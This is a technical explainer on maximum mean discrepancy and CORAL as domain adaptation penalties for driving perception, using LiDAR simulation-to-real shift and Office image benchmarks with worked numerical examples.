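# CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy: domain adaptation losses for driving perception

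## Why a network's features differ between training and deployment

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning concerned with models that train on one kind of data and must work on another. For a driving system, the two kinds might come from a simulator and a real street, two models of laser scanner, or dry weather and fog. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and correlation alignment (CORAL) measure how much two samples of data differ. Researchers have used them to train deep image networks, MMD from 2014 and CORAL from 2016, as penalties that grow when the network's internal responses to the two kinds of data differ more. They are attractive mostly because they reduce cost, since they need recordings from the place of use but no labels for those recordings.

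A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and measures the returning light to produce a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity (the strength of the returned light). A segmentation network assigns a class, such as car, pedestrian or background, to every point. Training one ordinarily requires scans in which somebody has already marked the class of each point, which is slow work. Even for camera images, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) puts the time needed to label a single picture from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, at about 90 minutes.

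For *SqueezeSegV2*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) took their training scans from the video game GTA-V instead. They collected 100,000 scans from a virtual car that drove itself around the game, which supplied a class for every point. Real scans have holes where pulses exceed the scanner's range, reflect off smooth surfaces as off a mirror, or go astray when the angle of incidence jitters. The simulated scans had no holes. They also lacked intensity values, which depend on surface materials and the scanner's sensitivity, both generally unknown. A network trained on these scans did badly on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings (the figures come later, with the other driving experiments). Wu and colleagues name the missing holes and intensity values as two important causes among several. *DPGLA (2025)* is a recent method for the same problem of adapting from synthetic to real LiDAR scans.

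The GTA-V scans are called the source domain, the labelled data on which the network trains, and the KITTI scans are called the target domain, the data it processes in deployment. Unsupervised domain adaptation means training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to do well on the target. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target data. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define a domain as a space of possible inputs, a space of possible labels and a probability distribution over the two, and they reserve "domain adaptation" for the case in which only the distribution changes. By that definition, adapting from the GTA-V scans to the KITTI scans did not quite qualify, because the simulated scans lacked the intensity channel. Wu and colleagues fixed this first by training a second network on unlabelled real scans to predict intensity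 from position, and using it to fill in the missing channel.

### How a difference in the scans becomes a difference in the features

SqueezeSegV2 projects each scan onto a sphere to produce something like an image, then passes it through a series of layers. An intermediate layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid of positions with a vector of channel values at each. A filter computes each channel value by combining a small patch of the layer below, often three positions by three.

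A 3 × 3 filter that averages the distances in its patch outputs 20 when a car door 20 metres away fills the patch in a simulated scan. If two of the nine pulses never return in a real scan, and the scan holds zeros in their place, the output is 7 × 20 / 9, or about 15.6. A door 15.6 metres away would give the same value in the simulator. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues fed a grid of random numbers into a 3 × 3 filter, deleted entries at random, and found that the error in the output grew with the rate of deletion.

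Later layers can make the problem worse. Many networks follow a filter with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a unit receives −1, 0.5 and 2 on three source scans, and so passes on 0, 0.5 and 2. If a change in the target data shifts these inputs down by 2, the unit receives −3, −1.5 and 0 and passes on three zeros, so its output no longer distinguishes the scans. A large upward shift is also harmful, because the ReLU then changes nothing and the layer becomes a linear function. Wu and colleagues argue that such shifts accumulate from layer to layer and may grow.

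The difference between the distributions of source and target features at a given layer is the feature gap. Measuring it means comparing whole collections of vectors, because no simulated scan has a real twin to set beside it. The simplest summaries of a collection are its mean and its covariance. The mean $m$ is the vector of channel averages. For $n$ feature vectors, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of channel $j$ in vector $i$, the covariance of channels $j$ and $k$ is

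$$C_{jk} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-m_j)(x_{ik}-m_k).$$

The covariance of channels $j$ and $k$ is positive when they tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. When $j = k$, it is the channel's variance, which measures how widely its values spread around their average. These numbers form the covariance matrix, which for 64 channels has 64 variances on its diagonal and 2,016 distinct covariances off it.

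The off-diagonal entries of a covariance matrix matter because two domains can differ even when every channel has the same mean and variance in both. Suppose a layer has two channels, with source vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and target vectors (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Each channel takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both domains, so every mean is 2 and every variance is 1. But the covariance of the two channels is +1 in the source and −1 in the target, so a classifier that relies on the channels agreeing would be unreliable on the target. CORAL compares covariance matrices directly. MMD compares means, but usually of transformed features, which can capture much more than the plain average does.

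There is direct evidence of this gap in ordinary networks. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) took photographs of the same object classes from two collections, one of them Bing search results, and ran them in batches through a network trained on a third. They recorded the mean and variance of every unit in one layer for each batch. A linear classifier given only those numbers could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The two collections formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, and Li and colleagues concluded that adapting only the output layer is not enough. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) reports a similar test on an unadapted network's features, in which a classifier distinguished Amazon images from webcam images with 99% accuracy.

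These are photographs of objects, not LiDAR scans, so they show that the gap exists but not how large it is in driving. Separability also doesn't show that the gap harms performance. A consistent difference in background colour would be enough to identify a collection, and it might never affect which class the network predicts.

### What exactly differs between the domains

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two ways:

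$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Kouw and Loog derive the standard types of shift by asking which factor changes while its partner stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but any given input keeps the same label. The standard remedy is to weight each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, so that examples typical of the target count for more. This requires the source to contain at least a few examples of everything that occurs in the target, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues call too strong. It fails in the GTA-V case because the simulator never produces a scan with holes, and no weighting of hole-free scans will yield one. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes that case better. It treats separately the situation in which the same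 physical objects, here cars and pedestrians, reach the model through an unknown distortion of their features. Aligning features looks most natural in this situation, since one can hope to undo the distortion.

Label shift (also "prior shift") is a change in how often each class occurs, with the appearance of each class unchanged: $p(y)$ differs and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Suppose one in ten upright clusters of points in the simulator is a pedestrian and the rest are posts, whereas in a city centre four in ten are pedestrians. The scanner returns a cluster with a shape that a pedestrian is three times as likely as a post to produce. In the simulator the odds of a pedestrian are 1/9 × 3, or one to three, a probability of 25%. In the city centre they are 4/6 × 3, or two to one, a probability of 67%. The same cluster is therefore more likely to be a post in the simulator and a pedestrian in the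 city centre. To correct for label shift, Lemberger and Panico multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The target frequencies are usually unknown, but under the assumption of pure label shift one can estimate them from unlabelled target data.

Label shift also changes the overall distribution of features, because a street with more pedestrians produces more pedestrian-like features. This increases an alignment penalty, just as missing points do, even though nothing is wrong with the features.

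The remaining type is concept shift, in which the same input calls for a different label. In driving data, it can arise simply because datasets use different labelling conventions. SemanticKITTI has 28 classes and nuScenes, another driving dataset, has 32 (Triess, Dreissig and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*). Researchers adapting from one to the other commonly merge the classes into a smaller shared set and discard those without a match. In pure concept shift, $p(x)$ is identical in the two domains. The features are a function of the inputs, so their distributions are identical too, and every alignment penalty is zero however many errors the network makes. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible here without labelled target data, because estimating how labels depend on inputs requires observing both together.

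The terms for types of shift vary across the literature. For instance, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift (2022)* also uses "concept shift" for a change in how each class looks while the class proportions stay the same, which would include much of the simulator problem.

Two real domains usually differ in several ways at once. According to Triess and colleagues, moving from one driving dataset to another usually changes both the town and the scanner, and often the season. They judge that a new scanner does more consistent harm than new weather or a new location. (Darkness has little effect on LiDAR, which emits its own light.) In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation with Self-Supervision and Gated Adapters*, Rochan, Aich and colleagues (2021) also address the significant drop in performance that occurs when training and test scans come from different sensors.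 *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a safety-engineering survey by car makers, suppliers and research institutes, lists changes in weather, camera set-up and how often each class appears as causes of such mismatches. Kouw and Loog warn that when several types of shift occur at once, learning may be impossible unless the two domains are related in a way that a method can exploit.

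### The loss that the methods share

The alignment methods bet on one such relation, and they have the same general form. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(X_S, Y_S) + \lambda\, D(F_S, F_T).$$

Neither term uses target labels. The first is the ordinary task loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions on source inputs $X_S$ fit their labels $Y_S$. In the second, $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the features the network computes from source and target inputs at a chosen layer, $D$ is the alignment penalty (MMD, CORAL or a related measure), and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

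At each training step, Wu and colleagues feed their network one batch of simulated scans and one batch of real scans. They compute the task loss on the simulated batch alone, add a variant of CORAL that measures the distance between the statistics of the network's outputs on the two batches, and adjust the weights to reduce the sum. This distance penalty is used only during training; afterwards the network runs on real scans like any other. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues had used the same sum with squared MMD as the penalty in *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014), and *Deep CORAL* (2016) builds a loss on correlations between layer activations. One can also penalise several layers at once, each with its own weight, as in the Deep CORAL formula in *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021).

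Neither the task loss nor the feature-gap penalty is of much use alone. A network that maps every input to the same feature vector has no feature gap, but it is useless. The task loss prevents this, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Tzeng and colleagues note that the penalty has no effect on the features if $\lambda$ is too low, and that the points all crowd together if it is too high. They chose 0.25, while Wu and colleagues used 10. These values are not comparable because the penalties have different scales, and a value of $\lambda$ found for one penalty or layer is a poor guide to the right value for another.

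Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula rests on an intuition. If the network gives source and target data nearly the same feature distribution, a classifier trained on the source features should work on the target features with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty only matches the distributions of features, while the classifier depends on how labels relate to features. In *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, Zhang (2021) considers the assumption that matching the first also matches the second usually invalid in practice. A longer discussion of how far matched features can be trusted follows the definitions of the penalties.

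### Other routes

Adversarial alignment has the same goal but uses no fixed formula for $D$. A second network learns to predict from the features which domain an input came from, and the first network learns to produce features that make this prediction fail. Image translation converts labelled source images or scans to resemble target ones, then trains the network on the converted data with the original labels. Self-training continues training the model on target data, using its own predictions as labels, including incorrect ones.

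Finally, developers can pay people to label target data. Active learning reduces the cost by selecting only the samples whose labels are expected to help most, typically those the network is least certain about, though Houben and colleagues consider its use in real data collection insufficiently demonstrated. Labelling costs more than the other methods, but it is the only one that can detect concept shift.

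## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing two samples of features through a kernel

MMD began as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two laboratories that measure gene activity in the same type of tissue. They want to know whether they can pool their data, or whether a difference in procedure has shifted one set. In domain adaptation, the two samples are the source and target features, and the test statistic becomes the penalty $D$.

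### Two definitions of the same distance

Let $p$ be the distribution of source features and $q$ the distribution of target features. Take any function $f$ that turns a feature vector into a single number, average it over each distribution, and subtract. If $p$ and $q$ are the same, the difference is zero for every $f$. If they are not, at least one bounded continuous $f$ gives some other value. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference that any function in a chosen class $F$ can reach:

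$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{f\in F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big).$$

The class $F$ has to be rich enough to detect real differences, but not too rich. If it held every bounded continuous function, then for finite samples one of them would usually equal 1 at each source vector and 0 at each target vector, and the samples would look very different even if they came from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues therefore use only smooth functions, and a kernel determines which functions count as smooth.

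A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores how similar two vectors are. The most common choice here is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. Behind every kernel of this type is a representation $\varphi(x)$, a list of numbers (possibly infinite) such that $k(x,y)$ is the inner product $\langle \varphi(x),\varphi(y)\rangle$. The literature often calls $\varphi$ a "feature map" too, but it is unrelated to the feature maps of a network's layers. The functions in the class are weighted sums of the numbers in the list, $f(x) = \langle f,\varphi(x)\rangle$, where the $f$ inside the brackets stands for the list of weights. The length of that list, $\lVert f\rVert$, must be at most 1, which for a Gaussian kernel rules out functions that swing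 sharply between nearby vectors.

The second definition needs no search over functions. Average the representations of all source features to get the mean embedding $\mu_p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\varphi(x)]$, do the same for the target, and measure the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_q\rVert.$$

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] = \langle f,\mu_p\rangle$. The difference in the first definition is then $\langle f,\mu_p-\mu_q\rangle$. Among all $f$ of length at most 1, this inner product is largest when $f$ points in the same direction as $\mu_p-\mu_q$. Its value is then the length of $\mu_p-\mu_q$, which matches the second definition.

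The $f$ that achieves the maximum is called the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at $t$ is the average similarity of $t$ to the source features minus its average similarity to the target features. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

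### From the definition to a number

Squaring the distance between the mean embeddings gives three terms, each of which involves only inner products of representations, and so only kernel values. Nobody has to write out $\varphi$. For source features $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and target features $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_b^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j),$$

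which is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two.

This estimate is biased upwards because the first two sums compare each vector with itself. Suppose both samples have 32 vectors and come from the same distribution, and two independent vectors have a Gaussian similarity of 0.5 on average. The true MMD is zero, but the expected estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.5)/32, or about 0.031. The unbiased version leaves out the self-comparisons and divides the first two sums by $m(m-1)$ and $n(n-1)$. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives this formula as the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. It is correct on average, but it can be negative even though the squared distance it estimates cannot.

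Whether MMD detects a difference between two samples depends on the kernel. For example, let the source features be {0, 2} and the target features {1, 1}. Under the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the four source products are 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1. The target products also average 1, and so do the cross products (0, 0, 2 and 2). The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, although the source features are spread out and the target features are not.

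With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, vectors at distance 0, 1 and 2 have similarities of 1, 0.607 and 0.135. The within-source average is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135)/4, or 0.568. The within-target average is 1 and the cross average is 0.607, so the biased squared MMD is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213, or about 0.355. The first definition gives the same result. Before scaling, the witness function equals −0.039 at both source points and −0.393 at the target point, a difference of 0.355. Dividing this difference by the function's length, 0.595, gives an MMD of 0.595, whose square is 0.355.

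The unbiased estimate for the same four numbers is 0.135 + 1 − 1.213, or about −0.078. It drops each vector's comparison with itself, which would otherwise make up half of each within-sample average because each sample has only two vectors.

### What each kernel can detect

A linear kernel has $\varphi(x)=x$, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean, and MMD is the distance between the two means. If we add a square to the representation, $\varphi(x)=(x,x^2)$, the source {0, 2} has a mean embedding of (1, 2) and the target {1, 1} has one of (1, 1). The distance is now 1 because the squared term reflects the difference in spread. When the features have their means subtracted, MMD with a kernel built only from second-order products compares covariances, which is essentially what CORAL does. But Gretton and colleagues point out that no polynomial kernel of degree two can separate distributions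 that share a mean and variance and differ only in kurtosis (roughly, how heavy their tails are).

A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same mean embedding, so that MMD is zero only when $p=q$. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x-y$ is characteristic if and only if the support of its Fourier transform is the whole space. For these kernels, squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences between $p$ and $q$ at each frequency, with the kernel's Fourier transform as the weights. If the weights are zero over a band of frequencies, two distributions can differ within that band and still have an MMD of zero.

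A characteristic kernel guarantees that the maximum mean discrepancy between two true distributions is positive whenever they differ. But the discrepancy may be tiny, and a finite sample may be too small to detect it from.

### The two-sample test

Two samples from the same distribution almost never give an estimate of exactly zero, so a test needs a threshold. Gretton and colleagues derive one that holds for any distribution. For two samples of $m$ vectors, a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test declares a difference when the biased MMD (not its square) exceeds $3.45\sqrt{2/m}$. In the example above, $m=2$ and the threshold is 3.45, but MMD with such a kernel can never exceed 1.41, so the test cannot detect any difference. The observed value of 0.595 would be significant with about 70 vectors per sample.

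This threshold is conservative by design. A more sensitive test pools the two samples, repeatedly draws two new sets from the pool, and checks how often their MMD is at least as large as that of the original samples.

No test is guaranteed to detect every difference between two distributions at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing $m^2$ vectors from $p$ and letting $q$ be the distribution that picks from that list at random. If $p$ is continuous, $q$ differs from it because $q$ can only repeat a finite list. Yet more than 60% of the time, a sample of $m$ vectors from $q$ contains no repeats and looks exactly like a sample from $p$. With only a thousand scans from each, a test would usually fail to distinguish a simulator that replays a million stored scenes from one that always generates new scenes.

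### MMD as a training penalty

In *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Ghifary, Kleijn and Zhang (2014) describe their work as the first study of MMD in neural networks. They applied a Gaussian-kernel MMD to the inputs of the 256 units in their network's single hidden layer. They used 1,410 images from ten classes of Office, a collection that shows the same object classes in Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital SLR photographs.

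On raw pixels, the penalty improved accuracy for all six source-target pairs. From Amazon to webcam, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 34.1%. In a separate test, the plain network reached 87.2% when trained and tested on webcam images, so the penalty recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy lost to the change of domain. Pre-training the network to reconstruct noisy images from both domains, without MMD, gave 32.5%, and combining the two techniques gave 35.0%. Ghifary and colleagues had assumed that a Gaussian kernel would detect any difference between the domains, but they concede that this may not be true.

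Later that year, Tzeng and colleagues added the penalty to a deep network in Deep Domain Confusion. They started from AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones (fc6, fc7 and fc8), pretrained on ImageNet. They inserted a 256-channel layer after fc7 and applied the penalty there. Their formula subtracts one domain's mean feature vector from the other's, so it is MMD with a linear kernel. The penalty is therefore zero for features of {0, 2} and {1, 1}, which differ but have the same mean.

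They also used MMD to design the network. Of the three fully connected layers, fc7 had the smallest MMD between Amazon and webcam images and the best target accuracy, so they put the new layer there. To set its width, they trained versions with 64 to 4,096 channels and kept the one with the smallest MMD. That width avoided the poor results at both extremes but was not the most accurate.

Deep Domain Confusion beat the earlier methods that Tzeng and colleagues compared it with by a wide margin. Much of that margin came from fine-tuning the network on source images, which some of those methods had not done. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) fine-tuned AlexNet on Amazon images alone and reached 61.6% accuracy on webcam images, compared with 61.8% for Deep Domain Confusion.

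Long and colleagues made two changes in Deep Adaptation Networks. They applied a separate MMD penalty to each of fc6, fc7 and fc8, because the later layers of a network are the most specialised to their training data. They also replaced the single kernel with a weighted sum of 33 Gaussian kernels, whose width parameter ranged from 1/256 to 256 times a typical value. During training, they kept adjusting the kernel weights to make the MMD large relative to its variance, while the network learned features that made the MMD small.

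Deep Adaptation Networks averaged 72.9% accuracy over six pairings in Office-31 (the full collection, with 31 classes), compared with 70.1% for the source-only model. Using several kernels on one layer gave 71.1% or 71.3%, depending on the layer, and using one kernel on several layers gave 71.5%, so the two changes contributed about equally. The adapted features of the two domains were still far from identical. Long and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the domains apart, and it did so more easily from the adapted features than from the raw inputs, although less easily than from unadapted features.

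Separate penalties on each layer can miss a difference between domains, because each layer's values can match while their combinations across layers do not. Suppose one channel in each of two layers takes the values (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two source images, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two target images. Each layer outputs one 0 and one 1 in both domains, so both MMDs are zero. In *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016) multiply the kernels of the different layers before averaging, so two images count as similar only if they are similar in every layer. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, the squared joint MMD in this example is about 0.155.

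The penalised layers include the output layer, which holds the predicted class probabilities. Long and colleagues used the joint distribution of features and predictions as a proxy for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. But predictions on the target may be wrong, and the penalty then matches features paired with the wrong classes.

Their comparison on Office-31 covers AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

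| Method | What the penalty compares | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | nothing | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| Deep Domain Confusion | one layer, one kernel | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| Deep Adaptation Networks | several layers separately, several kernels | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| Joint Adaptation Networks | several layers jointly | 76.0 | 84.3 |

The methods in the AlexNet column differ in more than their penalties, because the figure for Deep Adaptation Networks comes from the 2015 paper, where the first three convolutional layers stayed frozen, whereas the joint version fine-tuned all of them. ResNet-50 without adaptation (76.1%) also did as well as AlexNet with the best of these penalties (76.0%). On a second collection, whose domains are all the same size, the joint penalty improved ResNet-50 by 5.1 points, compared with 8.2 on Office-31. Long and colleagues suspect that unequal domain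 sizes cause part of the shift in Office-31.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The kernel width is the setting that needs the most care. In the example with {0, 2} and {1, 1}, increasing the width from 1 to 10 reduces the squared MMD from 0.355 to about 0.00007, because the kernel then gives every pair of points a similarity close to 1. If the width is close to zero, each vector is similar only to itself, and the estimate again doesn't show how the two samples relate. Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, as a compromise between these extremes. They call this a heuristic and leave the best choice open.

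MMD has a further problem as a training penalty that it does not have as a test, because the network learns from the penalty's slope, not its value. If all the source features are at one point and all the target features are at another, a distance $d$ away, then with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 the squared MMD is $2-2e^{-d^2/2}$ and its slope is $2de^{-d^2/2}$. At $d=1$ the slope is 1.2. At $d=5$ it is about 0.00004, so the penalty is almost at its maximum but hardly pulls the domains together. If each domain has some spread, the slope that remains comes from the within-domain terms, which push features of the same domain apart.

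Combining kernels of several widths helps with this. At $d=10$, a kernel of width 1 has no usable slope, but one of width 10 still has a slope of 0.12. In the 2016 paper, Long and colleagues mention vanishing gradients as a weakness of narrow kernels and try another remedy. They pass the features through extra layers trained to maximize the joint MMD, while the rest of the network is trained to minimize it, which makes the method similar to adversarial alignment. This raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points on both AlexNet and ResNet-50, about the size of the standard errors on individual pairings.

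High-dimensional features weaken the test too. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of kernel tests (their chance of detecting a real difference) falls polynomially as dimensions are added, if the comparison is "fair", meaning that the two distributions do not become more different as the dimension grows. They argue against a belief that kernel tests cope well with many dimensions. Gretton and colleagues had found a case in which performance improved with more dimensions, but such results can be misleading if each added dimension brings a difference of its own, because this makes the problem easier.

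Small batches make this worse. Suppose the channels are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the domains differ only in one channel, whose mean is one standard deviation higher in the target. Each batch has 32 vectors from each domain, and the kernel width is the median distance. With 64 channels, the true squared MMD is about 0.0047, and the unbiased estimate varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about 0.0034. With 4,096 channels, as in AlexNet's fc7, the true value drops to 0.00007, but the standard deviation drops only to 0.0004. A single batch then gives almost no information about the shift, so each training step mostly follows noise, although averaging over many batches helps.

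The last limit is cost. A full estimate compares every vector with every other, which takes about 2,000 kernel evaluations for two batches of 32 and about two million for two samples of 1,000. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose cost grows only linearly. It takes the vectors two at a time from each sample and averages

$$k(x_1,x_2)+k(y_1,y_2)-k(x_1,y_2)-k(x_2,y_1)$$

over these groups of four, so that each vector appears in only one group. The result is unbiased but noisier. In the 64-channel example, its standard deviation is about 0.019, more than five times that of the full estimate and four times the quantity it is meant to measure.

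Both Deep Adaptation Networks and Joint Adaptation Networks use the linear-time estimate. For a batch of a few dozen vectors, this seems to add noise for little benefit, because the 2,000 kernel evaluations in the full estimate take little compute next to a pass through the network. The reduction in compute matters more for large samples, which also have enough vectors to average out the extra noise.

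Much of the later work aims at stronger tests. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the MMDs from several kernels into one statistic that accounts for how they vary together. In a 2023 lecture, *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing*, Gretton gives the harder example of distinguishing CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from CIFAR-10.1, a later set collected to match it. He cites a 2020 method that learns the kernel with a deep network. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives an exact way to estimate the variance of MMD when the two samples differ in size, with computation that grows only slightly faster than the number of vectors. Sample sizes usually differ in driving, where a simulator can produce far more scans than a test vehicle records. With a variance estimate, developers could tell whether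 a measured feature gap is larger than chance would produce, but the estimate would not make the gap easier for a network to reduce.

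## CORAL: matching the covariances of two samples of features

With maximum mean discrepancy, the differences measured between two samples depend on the choice of kernel. CORAL always compares their covariance matrices. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) introduced it as a formula that takes four lines of Matlab and involves no neural network training. A longer chapter by the same authors, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), gives the derivation and uses Western films as an example of a target domain. Most people in Westerns wear hats, so a feature that responds to heads tends to rise and fall with one that responds to hats. CORAL gives the source features the same correlation before the classifier trains on them.

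### The closed-form method

The method starts by normalising every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 within each domain. It then looks for the linear map $A$ that brings the source covariance as close as possible to the target covariance:

$$\min_A \lVert A^\top C_S A - C_T\rVert_F^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix. If $C_S$ has full rank, meaning that the source features vary in every direction, one solution is

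$$A = C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}.$$

The square root of a covariance matrix keeps its principal directions and replaces the variance along each with the standard deviation. Multiplying the source features by $C_S^{-1/2}$ therefore "whitens" them, so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. Multiplying by $C_T^{1/2}$ then "recolours" them, giving them the covariance of the target features. Developers train an ordinary classifier on the recoloured source features with their original labels and apply it directly to the normalised target features.

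Suppose we skip the normalisation and have $C_S=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $C_T=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. Whitening halves the first channel and leaves the second alone. Recolouring leaves the first alone and doubles the second. The map is $A=\mathrm{diag}(1/2,\,2)$, which sends the source vector (2, 1) to (1, 2) and changes the source variances from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4. (Normalisation would have removed this particular difference by itself, so in practice the map mostly corrects correlations between channels.)

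This solution is not unique. The map $\mathrm{diag}(-1/2,\,2)$ also turns $C_S$ into $C_T$, because flipping the sign of a channel does not change its variance. If cars have positive values in the first channel and background has negative ones, this second map swaps their signs while still matching the covariances.

High-dimensional features rarely vary in every direction. The webcam part of Office has 795 images, so the covariance matrix of their 4,096 fc7 channels has rank at most 794. For such cases, Sun and colleagues give a version of the formula that uses only the directions with non-zero variance. This version is not always optimal, although they present it as such. In the earlier example of two channels that agree in the source and disagree in the target, all the source variation lies along one diagonal and all the target variation along the other. The formula then maps every centred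 source vector to zero, even though flipping the sign of one channel would match the covariances exactly.

The published code avoids the rank problem by adding 1 to every diagonal entry of both matrices, but this also makes the match incomplete. In the example with variances 4 and 1, the map becomes roughly diag(0.63, 1.58), and the source variances end up at 1.6 and 2.5 instead of the target's 1 and 4. Sun and colleagues tried adding amounts from 0 to 1 on two domain shifts and found similar accuracy throughout, so an exact match seems to have mattered little there.

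"Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation" also considers whitening both domains, which would save the recolouring step, but rejects this because source and target features probably occupy different subspaces. In the paper's experiments, mapping the target onto the source gave lower accuracy than mapping the source onto the target.

Sun and colleagues tested CORAL on Office-Caltech10, which has ten object classes in four domains, using SURF features, a hand-designed description of local image patches. Average accuracy over twelve shifts rose from 37.8% without adaptation to 46.7% with CORAL, and the best earlier method they compared reached 45.9%. The gain was much smaller with features from a deep network. On Office-31, closed-form CORAL averaged 70.4%, compared with 70.1% for a fine-tuned network without adaptation. Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the CORAL figure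 comes from a separate linear classifier trained on the network's fc7 features.

Sun and colleagues also built object detectors for webcam images from DSLR photographs, using background means and covariances from several collections. Mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 66.5 with statistics from the DSLR images and 68.1 with statistics from Amazon. It fell to 37.7 with statistics from 10,000 photographs in PASCAL, a general image collection. They conclude that statistics more distant from the two domains tend to give worse detectors, but their results include a large exception. Statistics from rendered grey objects on a white background were the most distant (1.0 on their scale, compared with 0.5 for PASCAL), yet they gave a score of 62.1.

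### The Deep CORAL loss

The closed-form method adjusts features that a network has already learned. In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko turned the same comparison into an alignment penalty, so that the network can learn features whose covariances match. For a layer with $d$ channels, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

with both covariance matrices computed from the current batch. For $C_S=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $C_T=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, the difference is $\mathrm{diag}(3,-3)$. The squares sum to 18 and $4d^2$ is 16, so the loss is 1.125. For the two channels that agree in the source and disagree in the target, the diagonals are equal and each off-diagonal entry differs by 2, which gives 8/16, or 0.5.

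The gradient for a source vector is $C_S-C_T$ times the vector's deviation from the source mean, divided by $d^2(n_S-1)$, where $n_S$ is the number of source vectors in the batch. For target vectors the sign is reversed. In the first example, a source vector that lies (2, 1) from its mean has a gradient proportional to (6, −3). A training step moves against the gradient, so this vector moves towards the mean in the first channel, where the source varies more than the target, and away from it in the second. Target vectors move the opposite way. Training therefore changes the features of both domains, whereas the closed-form method changes only those of the source.

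This gradient grows with the difference between the covariances, so it does not vanish for distant samples as the gradient of a narrow Gaussian kernel does. But it also grows with each vector's distance from the mean, which gives outliers a strong influence. The loss is also sensitive to the scale of the features, because doubling every feature multiplies both covariance matrices by 4 and the loss by 16.

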